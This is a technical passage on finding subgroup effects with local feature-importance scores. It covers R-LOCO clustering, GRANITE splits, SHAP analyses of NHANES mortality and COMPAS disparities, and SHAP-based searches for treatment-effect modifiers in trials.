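Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one region of a piecewise linear model, its average scores for features that do not define the region's boundaries depend only on the coefficients in that region. This result does not extend to the switching variable, since the score of $X_6$ above depends on both formulas.

If some members of a cluster belong in another cluster, the error in its average scores is proportional to their share. In the linear switch, when 10% of members come from the wrong half, the average score is 0.30 for $X_1$ and 0.03 for $X_3$, so the ranking is still correct.

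The model with products is more sensitive to clustering errors because its effects differ in size. Where they are active, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have an average score of 3, compared with 1/9 for $X_9$ and $X_{10}$. If just 4% of the observations in a cluster come from the region where $x_1x_2$ is active, and the rest have $x_9x_{10}$ active but not $x_1x_2$, then $X_1$ gets an average score of 0.12 and ranks above $X_9$. The strong effects also dominate the distances between rows, so the weak ones have little influence on how the algorithm groups observations. This is a likely reason R-LOCO recovered only 67% of the active features in this model, compared with 94% when it used the correct clusters.

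The number of clusters mattered less. The share recovered stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 for the linear switch and between 0.57 and 0.64 for the products when k-means used 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters. Using too many clusters reduces recovery little if each cluster is pure and large enough to average out the noise.

### Opposite slopes

Squared scores fail to separate groups when an effect changes sign between them, as in the simulation with opposite slopes. Amoukou and Brunel give the example $f(x) = x_2\,\operatorname{sign}(x_1)$, with both features symmetric around zero. Both squared scores equal $x_2^2$ whether $x_1$ is positive or negative, so R-LOCO cannot separate the two halves. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed differences, which gives each row two more entries, both equal to the prediction $f(x)$.

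The paper says that a clustering algorithm can now easily distinguish the halves. But the prediction identifies a half only when combined with the value of $x_2$, which is not in the row. The rows from both halves trace the same curve, so a clustering algorithm would separate positive predictions from negative ones rather than the two halves.

Clustering local slopes works better because the slope of $X_2$ is −1 in one half and +1 in the other, so the rows form two tight groups. *Model interpretation using improved local regression with variable importance* (Shimizu, Izbicki and de Carvalho, 2022) proposes a method of this kind called SupClus. It fits a weighted linear regression around each observation, much like LIME but with real observations instead of artificial ones. Its distance measure gives more weight to features that matter more near that observation. SupClus then clusters the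 coefficients and fits one linear model to the predictions in each cluster.

Slopes have their own drawback, because grouping by them can separate observations whose effects follow the same curve. In one of Shimizu and colleagues' simulations, the outcome rises with $X_1$ up to 0.5 and falls beyond it, and SupClus correctly divides the observations into two clusters. But no other feature changes this effect, so all the ICE curves for $X_1$ have the same shape, and the two clusters are the rising and falling parts of that curve.

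### Diabetes and California housing

The active features in real data are not known, so Amoukou and Brunel used a masking test. They trained boosted trees on a diabetes dataset and on California house prices. For each observation, they set the highest-scoring features to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. They then did the same with the lowest-scoring features, where a small change is better.

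On the diabetes data, R-LOCO did better than all the alternatives. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within clusters was no better than using each observation's own SHAP values. On the California data, R-LOCO was best at picking the three most important features, but FDT, a method that splits the data by rules, was slightly better beyond the third. R-LOCO was also best at identifying unimportant features.

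This test supports R-LOCO's rankings more than its groups, because a method can do well by ranking features correctly for most observations even if its clusters don't correspond to different effects. Setting a feature to zero can also create an implausible observation. For example, unless the data have been standardised, setting a California home's latitude to zero places it on the equator.

R-LOCO is fast for new observations because it only has to assign them to a region. On the California data this took 0.03 seconds, compared with 20.7 for SHAP and 34.7 for LIME. Including fitting and clustering, R-LOCO took 33.6 seconds.

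### Splitting by rules

To describe a cluster of scores in terms of the features, someone has to fit a tree to it. Other methods build the tree directly. FD-Trees (FDT), which Laberge and colleagues introduced in 2024, look for splits after which several explanation methods agree. GADGET, a closely related method from *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, chooses the split that most reduces the variation among local effects, summed over the features of interest (MCML, 2026).

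Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, place both methods in a common framework. They compare a feature's "pure" effect, which ignores interactions, with its "full" effect, which includes all of them:

$$\text{pure}_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_j, X_{-j})\big] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)], \qquad \text{full}_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_j, x_{-j})\big].$$

The pure effect is the partial dependence curve minus the average prediction. The full effect is the signed LOCO difference when features are independent. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the gap between the two consists entirely of interactions. GRANITE therefore tries many splits, recomputes both effects within each part, and keeps the split with the smallest total gap.

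One of their examples is $f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $X_2$ is either −1 or 1. Over the whole sample, the pure effect of $X_1$ is zero and its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. After a split on $X_2$, both effects are $3x_1$ where $X_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $X_2 = -1$. By the same reasoning, GRANITE would handle $x_2\,\operatorname{sign}(x_1)$, the function on which R-LOCO fails, because a split at $x_1 = 0$ completely removes the gap between the pure and full effects.

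On hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, GRANITE split mainly on the hour and whether it was a working day. The regions separated the commuting peaks of working days from the afternoon peak of other days. With boosted trees, one level of splits reduced the squared gap on test data to 30% of its original size, two levels to 12% and three levels to 4%. Results for a neural network and a random forest were similar. GRANITE can also search for regions where conditional and marginal explanations agree, which reduces the problems caused by correlated features.

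Rules work best when an effect changes abruptly. If the slope of one feature rises smoothly with another, as in the product $x_1x_2$ of two continuous features, the tree needs many regions to approximate it. Herbinger and colleagues partly avoid this with GRANITE, which keeps interactions between pairs of features and splits only to remove more complex ones. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of observations, so they used samples of 1,000. Such a sample would contain only about 50 members of a 5% subgroup.

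### Local MDI+ and Miami house prices

*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different kind of local score for tree-based models. A decision tree's predictions are the same as those of a linear regression with one column per split. Each column records whether an observation goes left, goes right or never reaches that split. The method adds the original features as columns and fits a regression that penalises large coefficients. A feature's local score is the total contribution of its columns to the observation's prediction, averaged over the trees in a forest.

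The scores were tested on Miami house prices by grouping homes into between 2 and 10 clusters and fitting an ordinary linear regression in each. Clustering homes by their Local MDI+ scores gave lower errors than clustering them by LIME or SHAP scores, and about 40% less error than one regression for all homes. The error fell steeply up to four clusters and then levelled off. With four clusters, one contained homes near the city centre, one homes in wealthy suburbs, and the other two smaller and larger homes in the outer suburbs.

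These groups are easy to recognise, but the lower error does not show that living area or location affects price differently in each. If prices rose with living area along the same curve everywhere, fitting a separate straight line to each part of the curve would also reduce the error. Comparing the regression coefficients between clusters would be more informative than comparing the total error.

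### When there is no subgroup

K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not the sample contains a subgroup effect. Consider $f(x) = x_1$, with $X_1$ uniform between −1 and 1. The slope is 1 for everyone, and the squared LOCO score is $x_1^2$. K-means with two clusters divides the observations at $|x_1| \approx 0.64$:

| Cluster | Share of observations | Average score of $X_1$ | Slope of $X_1$ |
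|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x_1\rvert$ below 0.64 | 64% | 0.14 | 1 |
| $\lvert x_1\rvert$ above 0.64 | 36% | 0.68 | 1 |

$X_1$ appears five times as important in one group as in the other. Comparing only average scores on fresh data would not expose the mistake, because the same cut would produce the same difference. The analyst has to compare the two groups' slopes or ICE curves. Clustering only the dispersion part of the LUCID score would avoid this error, since dispersion is 1/3 for every observation here.

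Affinity propagation chooses the number of clusters itself, but it can still split a continuous range of scores. SupClus compares one to five clusters by how well their linear models fit, and one cluster was enough for simulated data with the same slopes everywhere. GRANITE has a clearer way of showing that there are no subgroups, because the pure and full effects are equal in a model without interactions, so no split can improve on the full sample. GRANITE would also leave the rising and falling curve from the SupClus simulation undivided.

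A fitted forest usually contains slight interactions caused by noise, and a split can always reduce these a little. GRANITE undoes splits whose improvement is smaller than a penalty set by the user. The penalty therefore partly determines whether GRANITE reports a weak subgroup, and any subgroup it reports still needs a test on new outcomes.

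## Rare large effects in a mortality model

A plot with one dot per person shows an effect that only a few dozen people experience, even when a search for groups overlooks it. In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used such plots to look for rare risk factors for death. Their data came from NHANES I, a US health survey that began in the early 1970s. The data covered 14,407 people, 79 features and about twenty years of follow-up, and included 4,785 deaths.

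The model is a Cox model, which describes each person's hazard, or risk of dying at time $t$ after surviving until then:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{f(x)}.$$

The baseline $h_0$ is the same for everyone, and boosted trees compute $f$. The SHAP values divide $f(x)$ among the features on a log scale, so a SHAP value of +0.6 multiplies the hazard by $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$. In a Cox model this output is the log of a hazard ratio, although the SHAP software's notebook *NHANES I Survival Model* calls it the log odds of dying.

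### Reading a summary plot

A SHAP summary plot has one row per feature, sorted by mean absolute score, with the highest at the top. Each person has one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the person's score for that feature, and its colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up vertically where many people have similar scores.

Age ranks first in the mortality model, followed by sex. The row for sex has two clumps of dots because men have a higher predicted risk than women. The difference is about 0.6, equivalent to seven extra years of age. In the rows for many medical tests, most dots are near zero, with a long tail to the right.

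Lundberg and colleagues give blood protein as their example of a feature with low average importance and a long tail. A high level matters little for the sample as a whole but a great deal for the few people who have it. *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020), the Allen School's announcement of the paper, uses the same example. Systolic blood pressure is a milder case. In an earlier model of 9,932 people and 14 features, Lundberg and colleagues found that it had a large impact only for a minority with high readings.

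The rare effects in the 2020 model always extend to the right, toward higher predicted mortality. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that there are many ways to die abnormally early when a measurement is out of range, but few ways to live abnormally long.

### A rare value or a different effect

A long tail does not show that a feature has a subgroup effect. The people in the tail may simply have a rare value that would raise anyone's risk. Two invented models, both with independent features, illustrate the difference:

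- In the first, a high protein level adds 1 to the log hazard of anyone who has it, and 2% of people do.
- In the second, 10% of people have a high level, but it adds 1 only for those over 70, who make up a fifth of the sample.

In the first model, the score is +0.98 for the 2% of people with a high level and −0.02 for everyone else. In the second, the tail again contains 2% of the sample. These are the people over 70 with a high level, and their score is +0.54. The other people with a high level, 8% of the sample, have a score of +0.09, which is leakage. The mean absolute scores are almost equal, at 0.039 in the first model and 0.036 in the second.

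Plotting the scores against protein and colouring the dots by age shows the difference between the two models. In the first model, everyone with a high protein level has the same score regardless of age, while in the second, the dots at a high level form two clumps, one for each age group. In a summary plot, red dots both near zero and in the tail also suggest that the same high value has different effects.

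By this standard, the evidence suggests that the large effects of blood protein come from a rare value. Lundberg and colleagues describe the people in the tail as having high protein, but do not say that the same level is harmless in others.

### Blood pressure at different ages

Blood pressure is a better candidate for an effect that varies between people. Lundberg and colleagues plotted the blood pressure scores against the readings and coloured the dots by age. At a reading of 180 mmHg, the scores range from about 0.2 to 0.6, and high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more for younger people. In a separate model of chronic kidney disease, with 3,939 patients, they found a similar spread in scores at the same blood pressure, partly due to differences in blood urea nitrogen.

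Leakage can make a score positive even when the feature has no effect, so although all the scores at 180 mmHg are positive, high blood pressure may not raise the predicted risk at every age. If the average score at 180 mmHg is 0.4, the correction described earlier (double the score and subtract the average) gives full effects from zero to 0.8.

Correlation is a second complication, because blood pressure tends to rise with age. With the interventional value function, a model without interactions gives everyone with the same reading the same score, so any vertical spread is evidence of an interaction in the model. With the observational value function, it isn't. Suppose the log hazard is $ax_1 + bx_2$, where $x_1$ is blood pressure and $x_2$ is age, both standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The conditional SHAP value of blood pressure is then

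$$\phi_1 = ax_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(bx_1 - ax_2).$$

In the linear model, older people get lower scores than younger people with the same blood pressure, although blood pressure has the same effect on everyone. The algorithm behind the earlier, 14-feature model approximates the observational form, so correlation could account for some of the spread by age in its plots. In the linear model, correlation separates the scores for each age into parallel lines, whereas a real interaction would make the lines diverge.

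Lundberg and colleagues also separate interactions from the rest of each score. Their SHAP interaction value for features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{2\,(p-1)!}\Big[v_{S\cup\{i,j\}} - v_{S\cup\{i\}} - v_{S\cup\{j\}} + v_S\Big],$$

where $p$ is the number of features. The bracket measures how much more the two features contribute together than separately, and each feature gets half. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect. In the earlier study by Lundberg and colleagues, the main effect of blood pressure had very little vertical spread, and the interaction with age accounted for most of the spread in the original scores.

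Correlation could still be the cause. The linear example contains no interaction, but the observational form gives it an interaction value of $-\tfrac{\rho}{2}(bx_1 + ax_2)$ and a main effect of $(a + \rho b)x_1$. The main effect has no vertical spread, as in the published plot. ICE curves for people of different ages would settle the question, because they would be parallel in the linear model.

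The choice of value function also affects which patterns are visible. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) compares the standard tree algorithm with an alternative called Eject, using a model of ten-year survival in NHANES I. For the first few patients, the standard scores for age were roughly 50% larger than the Eject scores. Plots of the standard scores against feature values showed a clear trend for pulse pressure and for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. These trends were much less clear in the Eject scores for the same model and patients.

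### Other ways to summarise the scores

With hundreds of features, nobody can study every plot. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, asked whether a few more summary statistics would help. They compared the mean absolute SHAP value with three alternatives:

| Statistic | Definition | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest score minus lowest | Finding features that matter greatly for at least a few people |
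| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | Finding features that matter for a larger subset |
| Frequency in the top three | Share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores | Finding features that often matter, whatever the size of the score |

One of the two models used the Adult data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score, at 0.73, but was in the top three for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean absolute score, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%.

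The other model was a Cox model of the NHANES data. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count also ranked highly by typical range. Okeson and colleagues infer that the white count matters for a larger subset of people, and that a few outliers may explain the large range of the red count.

The typical range can miss the kind of effect Lundberg and colleagues were looking for. In the first protein model above, a high level multiplies the hazard by 2.7, but only 2% of people have a high level. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores are both −0.02, so the typical range is zero. The full range is 1, but it would also be 1 if only one person had a high level. None of these statistics can distinguish a rare value from a subgroup effect, because they do not use the feature's value.

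Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten practitioners, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten relied on rankings by mean absolute score somewhere in their work, for example to check that a model was using sensible features or to decide which features to examine. They knew that the mean could be a poor summary, and some pointed out that it undervalues features that are rarely present but highly influential when present.

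Seven of the ten returned for the main study. They first described a model using the usual ranking and the SHAP plots, then saw the three other rankings. Five of them looked for features whose rank changed and tried to find out why. The extra rankings made participants less certain that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped, but participants worried about how long the comparison would take. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the change may have come from looking at the model for longer.

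One participant noticed diastolic blood pressure in one of the new rankings, then found a group of patients with readings below 20, which is hardly realistic. The values were probably missing or wrongly entered. An extreme score can therefore come from a recording error as well as from a rare value or a subgroup effect.

### Searching for feature importance disparities

An algorithm can also search for the people whose scores are unusual. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, look for a feature $j$ and a subgroup $g$ whose average score is as far as possible from the average for everyone:

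$$\Bigg|\frac{\sum_i g(x^{(i)})\,\phi_j(x^{(i)})}{\sum_i g(x^{(i)})} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\phi_j(x^{(i)})\Bigg|.$$

Here $\phi_j$ can be any local score, and $g$ is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. A person belongs to the subgroup if a weighted sum of their protected features, such as race, sex, age and marital status, exceeds a threshold.

The algorithm looks for the subgroup with the largest total score within a set size range, such as 1% to 5% of the sample. In each round it does the following:

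1. Give each person a cost, equal to minus their score plus a penalty that is the same for everyone.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the cost from the protected features.
3. Put everyone with a negative predicted cost in the subgroup.
4. Adjust the penalty if the subgroup is too large or too small.

A second run with the signs reversed finds unusually low scores. Chang and colleagues prove that the search gets close to the best subgroup if it solves each round exactly, but the regression solves each round only approximately. If the regression has an intercept, changing the penalty changes only the intercept. The search then amounts to regressing the scores on the protected features once and selecting the people with the highest predicted scores.

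They applied the search to four datasets: Portuguese students' grades, COMPAS records of criminal defendants, a bank's marketing calls (30,488 records) and US census data from Folktables. They measured importance with SHAP, LIME, gradients and regression coefficients. The table shows the largest SHAP disparities for three of the datasets. COMPAS appears twice because it has two outcomes.

| Data and outcome | People | Feature | Average score, everyone | Average score, subgroup | Subgroup's share |
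|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, mathematics grade | 395 | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2% |
| COMPAS, reoffending within two years | 6,172 | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% |
| COMPAS, risk score from 1 to 10 | 6,172 | Age | 0.06 | 2.35 | 7% |
| Folktables, income above $50,000 | 50,008 | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% |

The paper reports that, according to LIME, age was on average 225 times as important in one Folktables subgroup as in the whole population. The rounded averages in the paper's table, about 0.11 in magnitude for the subgroup and 0.0007 for the population, give a ratio nearer 160. Neither ratio is very informative, because positive and negative scores largely cancel over the whole sample, leaving a denominator close to zero.

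A more basic problem is that the averages depend on the feature's values as well as its effect. In a linear model with slope $\beta$ for everyone, a subgroup's average SHAP value is $\beta$ times the difference between the subgroup's mean and the overall mean of the feature. The search will therefore find a group with unusual values of the feature even if the feature has the same effect on everyone. In the COMPAS data, the subgroups with the largest LIME disparities for age consisted mainly of young people who were not Asian. Because their ages are unusual, this disparity could arise without any difference in the effect of age. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between the scored feature and the features defining the subgroup can contribute to a disparity.

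Their own simulation shows the opposite weakness. They generated data for 4,000 people with three further features, two of them with mean 100. The outcome was the sum of the three features plus noise, except that $x_2$ had a slope of 50 instead of 1 among older Hispanic people, about 13% of the sample. The largest disparities were 27.1 for being Hispanic, 10.6 for age and only 1.8 for $x_2$, the feature whose slope changed. The next largest was 0.03. Without the altered slope, no disparity exceeded 0.13.

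The ranking results from averaging signed scores. Within the subgroup, the SHAP value of $x_2$ is proportional to $x_2 - 100$, which averages zero whatever the slope, so in theory the search should give no disparity for $x_2$. The higher slope also raises the subgroup's average outcome by 4,900. SHAP attributes that rise to ethnicity and age, which is why the search identified these switching variables. Scores as small as 27 do not fit a rise of this size, so the published description may omit a rescaling. Comparing the slopes of the scores inside and outside the subgroup would reveal the difference in the effect of $x_2$.

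### What the held-out data test

Chang and colleagues chose the subgroups on 80% of each dataset and measured the disparities on the other 20%, except for the student dataset, which they split in half. The subgroups' shares of the sample differed between the two parts by less than half a percentage point on average, or by about 2.5 points in the student dataset. The disparities in SHAP, LIME and gradient scores were also very similar in both parts.

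This guards against groups that look unusual only because the search tried so many. But these scores don't use the new outcomes, so an artifact of the fit would reappear in them.

The regression version is a stronger test. It compares a feature's coefficient in the subgroup with its coefficient in the whole sample, and estimates both again from the held-out outcomes. Because a coefficient is a slope, a subgroup with unusual values but the same linear effect would show no systematic difference. These disparities held up less well, which Chang and colleagues attribute to unstable estimates in small subgroups. In the student data, the coefficient for having a father who works from home fell from 21.7 in the whole sample to −4.0 in a subgroup of 3%. In half of the 395 students, that subgroup had the weight of about six students, far too few to estimate the effects of 32 features.

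In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences had unusually high SHAP values in a subgroup of about 9%, consisting largely of Native American and African American men. Training a separate model for this subgroup raised accuracy there by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. This suggests that a single model performed poorly on the subgroup. It does not show that prior offences have a different effect in this group, because the separate model could use every feature differently.

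## A treatment that helps only some patients

Blood pressure and prior offences are not randomly assigned, so a subgroup effect in a model that uses them may only reflect other differences between people. In a randomised trial, one feature, the treatment, is assigned at random. If its effect then differs between groups of patients, that must be due to the treatment, not to some difference between those who received it and those who did not.

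### The effect given a patient's features

Each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. A trial reveals only one of them, so nobody observes the effect on a single patient. Analysts instead estimate the average effect among patients with the same features, called the conditional average treatment effect:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\big].$$

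The effect $\tau(x)$, which papers often call individualised, isn't truly individual, because two patients with the same recorded features can respond differently (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*). With randomisation, $\tau(x)$ equals the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated patients with features $x$, which can be estimated from the data.

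Clinical researchers call a feature prognostic if it predicts the outcome whether or not the patient is treated. They call it predictive, or an effect modifier, if $\tau(x)$ varies with it, so that it predicts who benefits. A feature can be both prognostic and predictive.

### Responders and non-responders

Suppose the outcome is

$$Y = x_1 + t\,\mathbf{1}(x_2 > 0),$$

where $t$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. A coin toss decides $t$, and half the patients are responders, with $x_2 > 0$. $X_1$ is prognostic and $X_2$ is an effect modifier. The average treatment effect is 0.5.

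The treatment is a switched feature, so the earlier SHAP formula applies, with $t$ measured from its mean of 0.5. The table compares the resulting SHAP value with the contrast $f(x, 1) - f(x, 0)$, the model's prediction for the patient with treatment minus its prediction without treatment.

| Patient | SHAP value of treatment | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Treated responder | +0.375 | 1 |
| Untreated responder | −0.375 | 1 |
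| Treated non-responder | +0.125 | 0 |
| Untreated non-responder | −0.125 | 0 |

A treated non-responder gained nothing from the treatment but has a positive SHAP value for it. This is leakage from the responders.

The contrast is the difference between the two points of the treatment's ICE curve. It keeps $x_2$ at the patient's own value, so treatment effects at other values of $x_2$ don't enter into it. Its sign can show harm as well as benefit, and it doesn't depend on which treatment the patient received. Switching the treatment doesn't produce an implausible input, because any patient in the trial could have been in either arm.

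### What the contrast requires

The contrast is only as accurate as the fitted model. If the model misses the interaction and gives everyone a treatment effect of 0.5, the contrast is 0.5 for every patient.

The same happens if nobody recorded $x_2$. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) warns that health professionals may then mistake an absence of known effect modifiers for evidence that the treatment works equally well for everyone. In the example, the variance of the outcomes would still be a clue, because it is 0.25 higher in the treated arm. A treatment that added the same amount to every patient's outcome would leave the variance unchanged.

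The trial must also be large enough. Sechidis and colleagues note that most trials are designed to detect an effect in the whole population and are often too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. With $n$ patients divided equally between the arms and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the overall effect and $4\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients. In the example, the difference between responders and non-responders is twice the average effect, so both are equally easy to detect. This assumes that the analyst chose $x_2$ and its cut-off in advance.

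### SHAP values of the estimated effect

With many candidate features, an analyst can look for effect modifiers by applying SHAP to the estimated treatment effect instead of the predicted outcome. In the example, if $X_1$ is standard normal, the mean absolute SHAP values for the outcome are 0.80 for $X_1$ and 0.25 for $X_2$. For the treatment effect, they are 0 and 0.5.

Leakage can still occur. Suppose the treatment adds 1 to the outcome only when $x_7$ and $x_8$ are both positive, and each is positive in half the patients, independently of the other. A patient with only $x_7$ positive gains nothing, and changing $x_7$ would not alter that, but the SHAP value of $X_7$ for the treatment effect is +0.125.

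Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues (2025), in *Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers*, tested how well this approach finds effect modifiers. Many estimators of $\tau(x)$ combine several models, which makes SHAP values awkward to compute. Svensson and colleagues therefore fit a surrogate model, a set of boosted trees that predicts the estimated effect from the patient's features, and compute SHAP values for that model. The surrogate did about as well as a more direct calculation for the two estimators that allow one.

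In the main simulation, two of 19 features modified the treatment effect and seven others were prognostic. The treatment helped a third of patients, by 0.665 on average, but the average effect over all patients was only 0.012. The prognostic features made the outcome vary at least eight times as much as the treatment effect did. In an observational version, patients with a poor prognosis were more likely to receive the treatment, and the data included every feature that influenced this choice. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which a true effect modifier had the highest mean absolute SHAP value. Random guessing would pick one about 10% of the time.

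| Estimator | How it estimates the effect | Trial, 500 patients | Trial, 1,000 | Observational, 500 | Observational, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | Fits a separate outcome model in each arm and subtracts | 0% | 27% | 0% | 6% |
| S-learner | Fits one model with treatment as an input and takes the contrast | 70% | 98% | 22% | 63% |
| X-learner | Fills in each patient's missing outcome, then models the differences | 11% | 73% | 34% | 82% |
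| R-learner | Removes what the features predict about outcome and treatment, then relates the remainders | 48% | 91% | 38% | 89% |
| DR-learner | Corrects the predicted difference using actual outcomes and treatment probabilities | 49% | 91% | 32% | 82% |
| Causal forest | Grows trees that split where the treatment effect differs most | 18% | 28% | 12% | 15% |

The T-learner does badly because its two models estimate the prognostic effects separately, and any disagreement between them looks like a varying treatment effect. If a prognostic feature has a slope of 2 and the two models recover 90% and 80% of it, the treatment effect appears to change by 0.2 per unit of that feature. When Svensson and colleagues removed the prognostic effects, the T-learner did at least as well as the other estimators.

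The S-learner did best in the trial, but it can shrink the effect too much. In a single run with 20 features, the treatment added 1 to the outcome only when $x_7$ and $x_8$ were both positive, as in the example above, so the exact mean absolute SHAP value of $X_8$ was 0.25. The T-learner's estimate was close, at 0.237, but its estimate for a feature that was only prognostic was 0.270. The S-learner's estimate for $X_8$ was only 0.140, but its estimates for all features other than the two effect modifiers were at most 0.031. It therefore ranked the features correctly while understating how much the effect varied.

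Local scores can make a false effect modifier look convincing. In each run, Svensson and colleagues also picked the feature whose local SHAP values correlated most strongly with the estimated effect. In the trial with 1,000 patients, that feature was a true effect modifier in 97% of runs with the S-learner but 3% with the T-learner. Yet the T-learner's SHAP values for the two true effect modifiers followed the correct curves closely, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.82. An analyst would therefore see accurate curves for the true modifiers alongside spurious patterns for other features.

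They then applied all six estimators to synthetic data based on a schizophrenia trial, with 301 patients, no significant overall effect and little reason to expect a subgroup. Three estimators ranked years since diagnosis first and the other three ranked a symptom score first, but a ranking always has a top feature, even when no feature modifies the effect. The T-learner's plots seemed to show clear cut-offs, while the plots for the R-learner and DR-learner were much flatter.

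In a trial of acupuncture for chronic headache, by contrast, the estimators generally agreed that initial headache severity mattered most. The SHAP plots suggested a cut-off around 45 points, and a test for a different effect above 45 gave a p-value below 0.001. That p-value is too low because the test used the same 301 patients as the plots. Another method also put its first split at 28.5 rather than 45. If acupuncture reduced every patient's score by the same percentage, the scores of patients with severe headaches would still fall by more points.

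### Testing whether a feature modifies the effect

A formal test needs a definition of importance that doesn't depend on one fitted model. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, study three local measures, each a function of the patient's features:

- Keep-one-in is the average effect among patients with the same value of feature $j$, minus the overall average: $\mathbb{E}[\tau(X)\mid X_j = x_j] - \mathbb{E}[\tau(X)]$.
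- Leave-one-out is the signed LOCO difference for the treatment effect: $\tau(x) - \mathbb{E}[\tau(X)\mid X_{-j} = x_{-j}]$.
- The Shapley value is conditional SHAP with the treatment effect in place of the prediction.

Each measure can be close to zero for a feature that modifies the effect:

| Situation | Measures close to zero |
|---|---|
| The feature matters only through interactions | Keep-one-in |
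| It is highly correlated with one other feature | Leave-one-out |
| It is highly correlated with many others | Leave-one-out, Shapley |
| It matters only in combination with some of the others | Keep-one-in, leave-one-out |
| It matters only in combination with all the others | Keep-one-in, Shapley |

For example, suppose the treatment effect $\tau(x)$ is +1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and −1 when they differ, and $X_3$ is a copy of $X_1$. If all signs are equally likely and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, keep-one-in is zero for all three features. Leave-one-out is also zero for $X_1$, because its copy supplies the same information. The Shapley value is the only one of the three measures that is nonzero for $X_1$, at $\tau(x)/6$. But when a feature matters only in combination with all the others, its Shapley value is $\tau(x)$ divided by the number of features, which is small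 if there are many.

The test's null hypothesis is that a measure is zero for every patient. Since the data provide little information about its value at any single point, Morzywołek and colleagues first smooth it in a way that preserves any non-zero pattern. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the feature matters for some patients, but not which ones. They also describe a version of the test for a chosen region of the feature space, which could be used to check a proposed subgroup. In simulations with 250 to 2,000 people, the main test controlled false positives but often missed real effects in small samples.

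They applied it to 597 previously infected adults in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, of whom 305 had received the vaccine and 292 a placebo. The outcome was the level of antibodies against the Omicron BA.1 variant on day 43, on a log scale. The p-values in the table are adjusted for testing six features.

| Feature | Keep-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | below 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.017 |
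| Initial BA.1 antibodies | 0.008 | 0.51 | 0.0498 |

None of the other four features, which included age and sex, had an adjusted p-value below 0.25. The adjustment treats each measure separately. Adjusting for all 18 tests together would raise the Shapley p-value for initial antibodies to about 0.07.

People with low initial antibody levels gained more from the vaccine, and Morzywołek and colleagues suggest that those with high levels had less room for an increase. The estimated effect was lowest in Japan, Kenya and Mexico, where antibody levels in the placebo group were notably higher. Country and initial antibodies therefore seem to carry overlapping information, which would explain why neither appears especially important under leave-one-out, though the modest sample size could also be the reason.

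The analysis included only people who received both doses without major protocol violations. This selection after randomisation could make the two arms less comparable, which would weaken a causal reading. Even without this problem, the trial randomised who received the vaccine, not where they lived, so the result does not imply that someone who moved from Japan to Ghana would respond better.

### When doctors choose the treatment

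In observational data, treated and untreated patients can differ before treatment begins. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, give the example of targeted cancer drugs, which doctors prescribe more often to patients with advanced disease. For a set of recorded features $S$, they define the confounding bias as

$$b_S(x_S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=1, x_S] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=0, x_S]}_{\text{observed difference}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\tau(X)\mid x_S]}_{\text{causal effect}}.$$

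This bias can create an apparent subgroup effect. Suppose a treatment does nothing, half of all patients have severe disease, and severe disease lowers the outcome by 2. In one hospital, treatment is unrelated to severity. In another, doctors treat 75% of severe cases and 25% of mild ones. The average difference in outcome between treated and untreated patients is zero in the first hospital and $-2 \times (0.75 - 0.25) = -1$ in the second. If the data don't record severity, the treatment appears to harm patients only in the second hospital.

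The bias can also hide a subgroup effect. If the treatment adds 1 in the second hospital and nothing in the first, the observed difference is zero in both. No choice of local score would fix this, because even a perfect model of the recorded data would show no difference in the second hospital. New patients from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake either.

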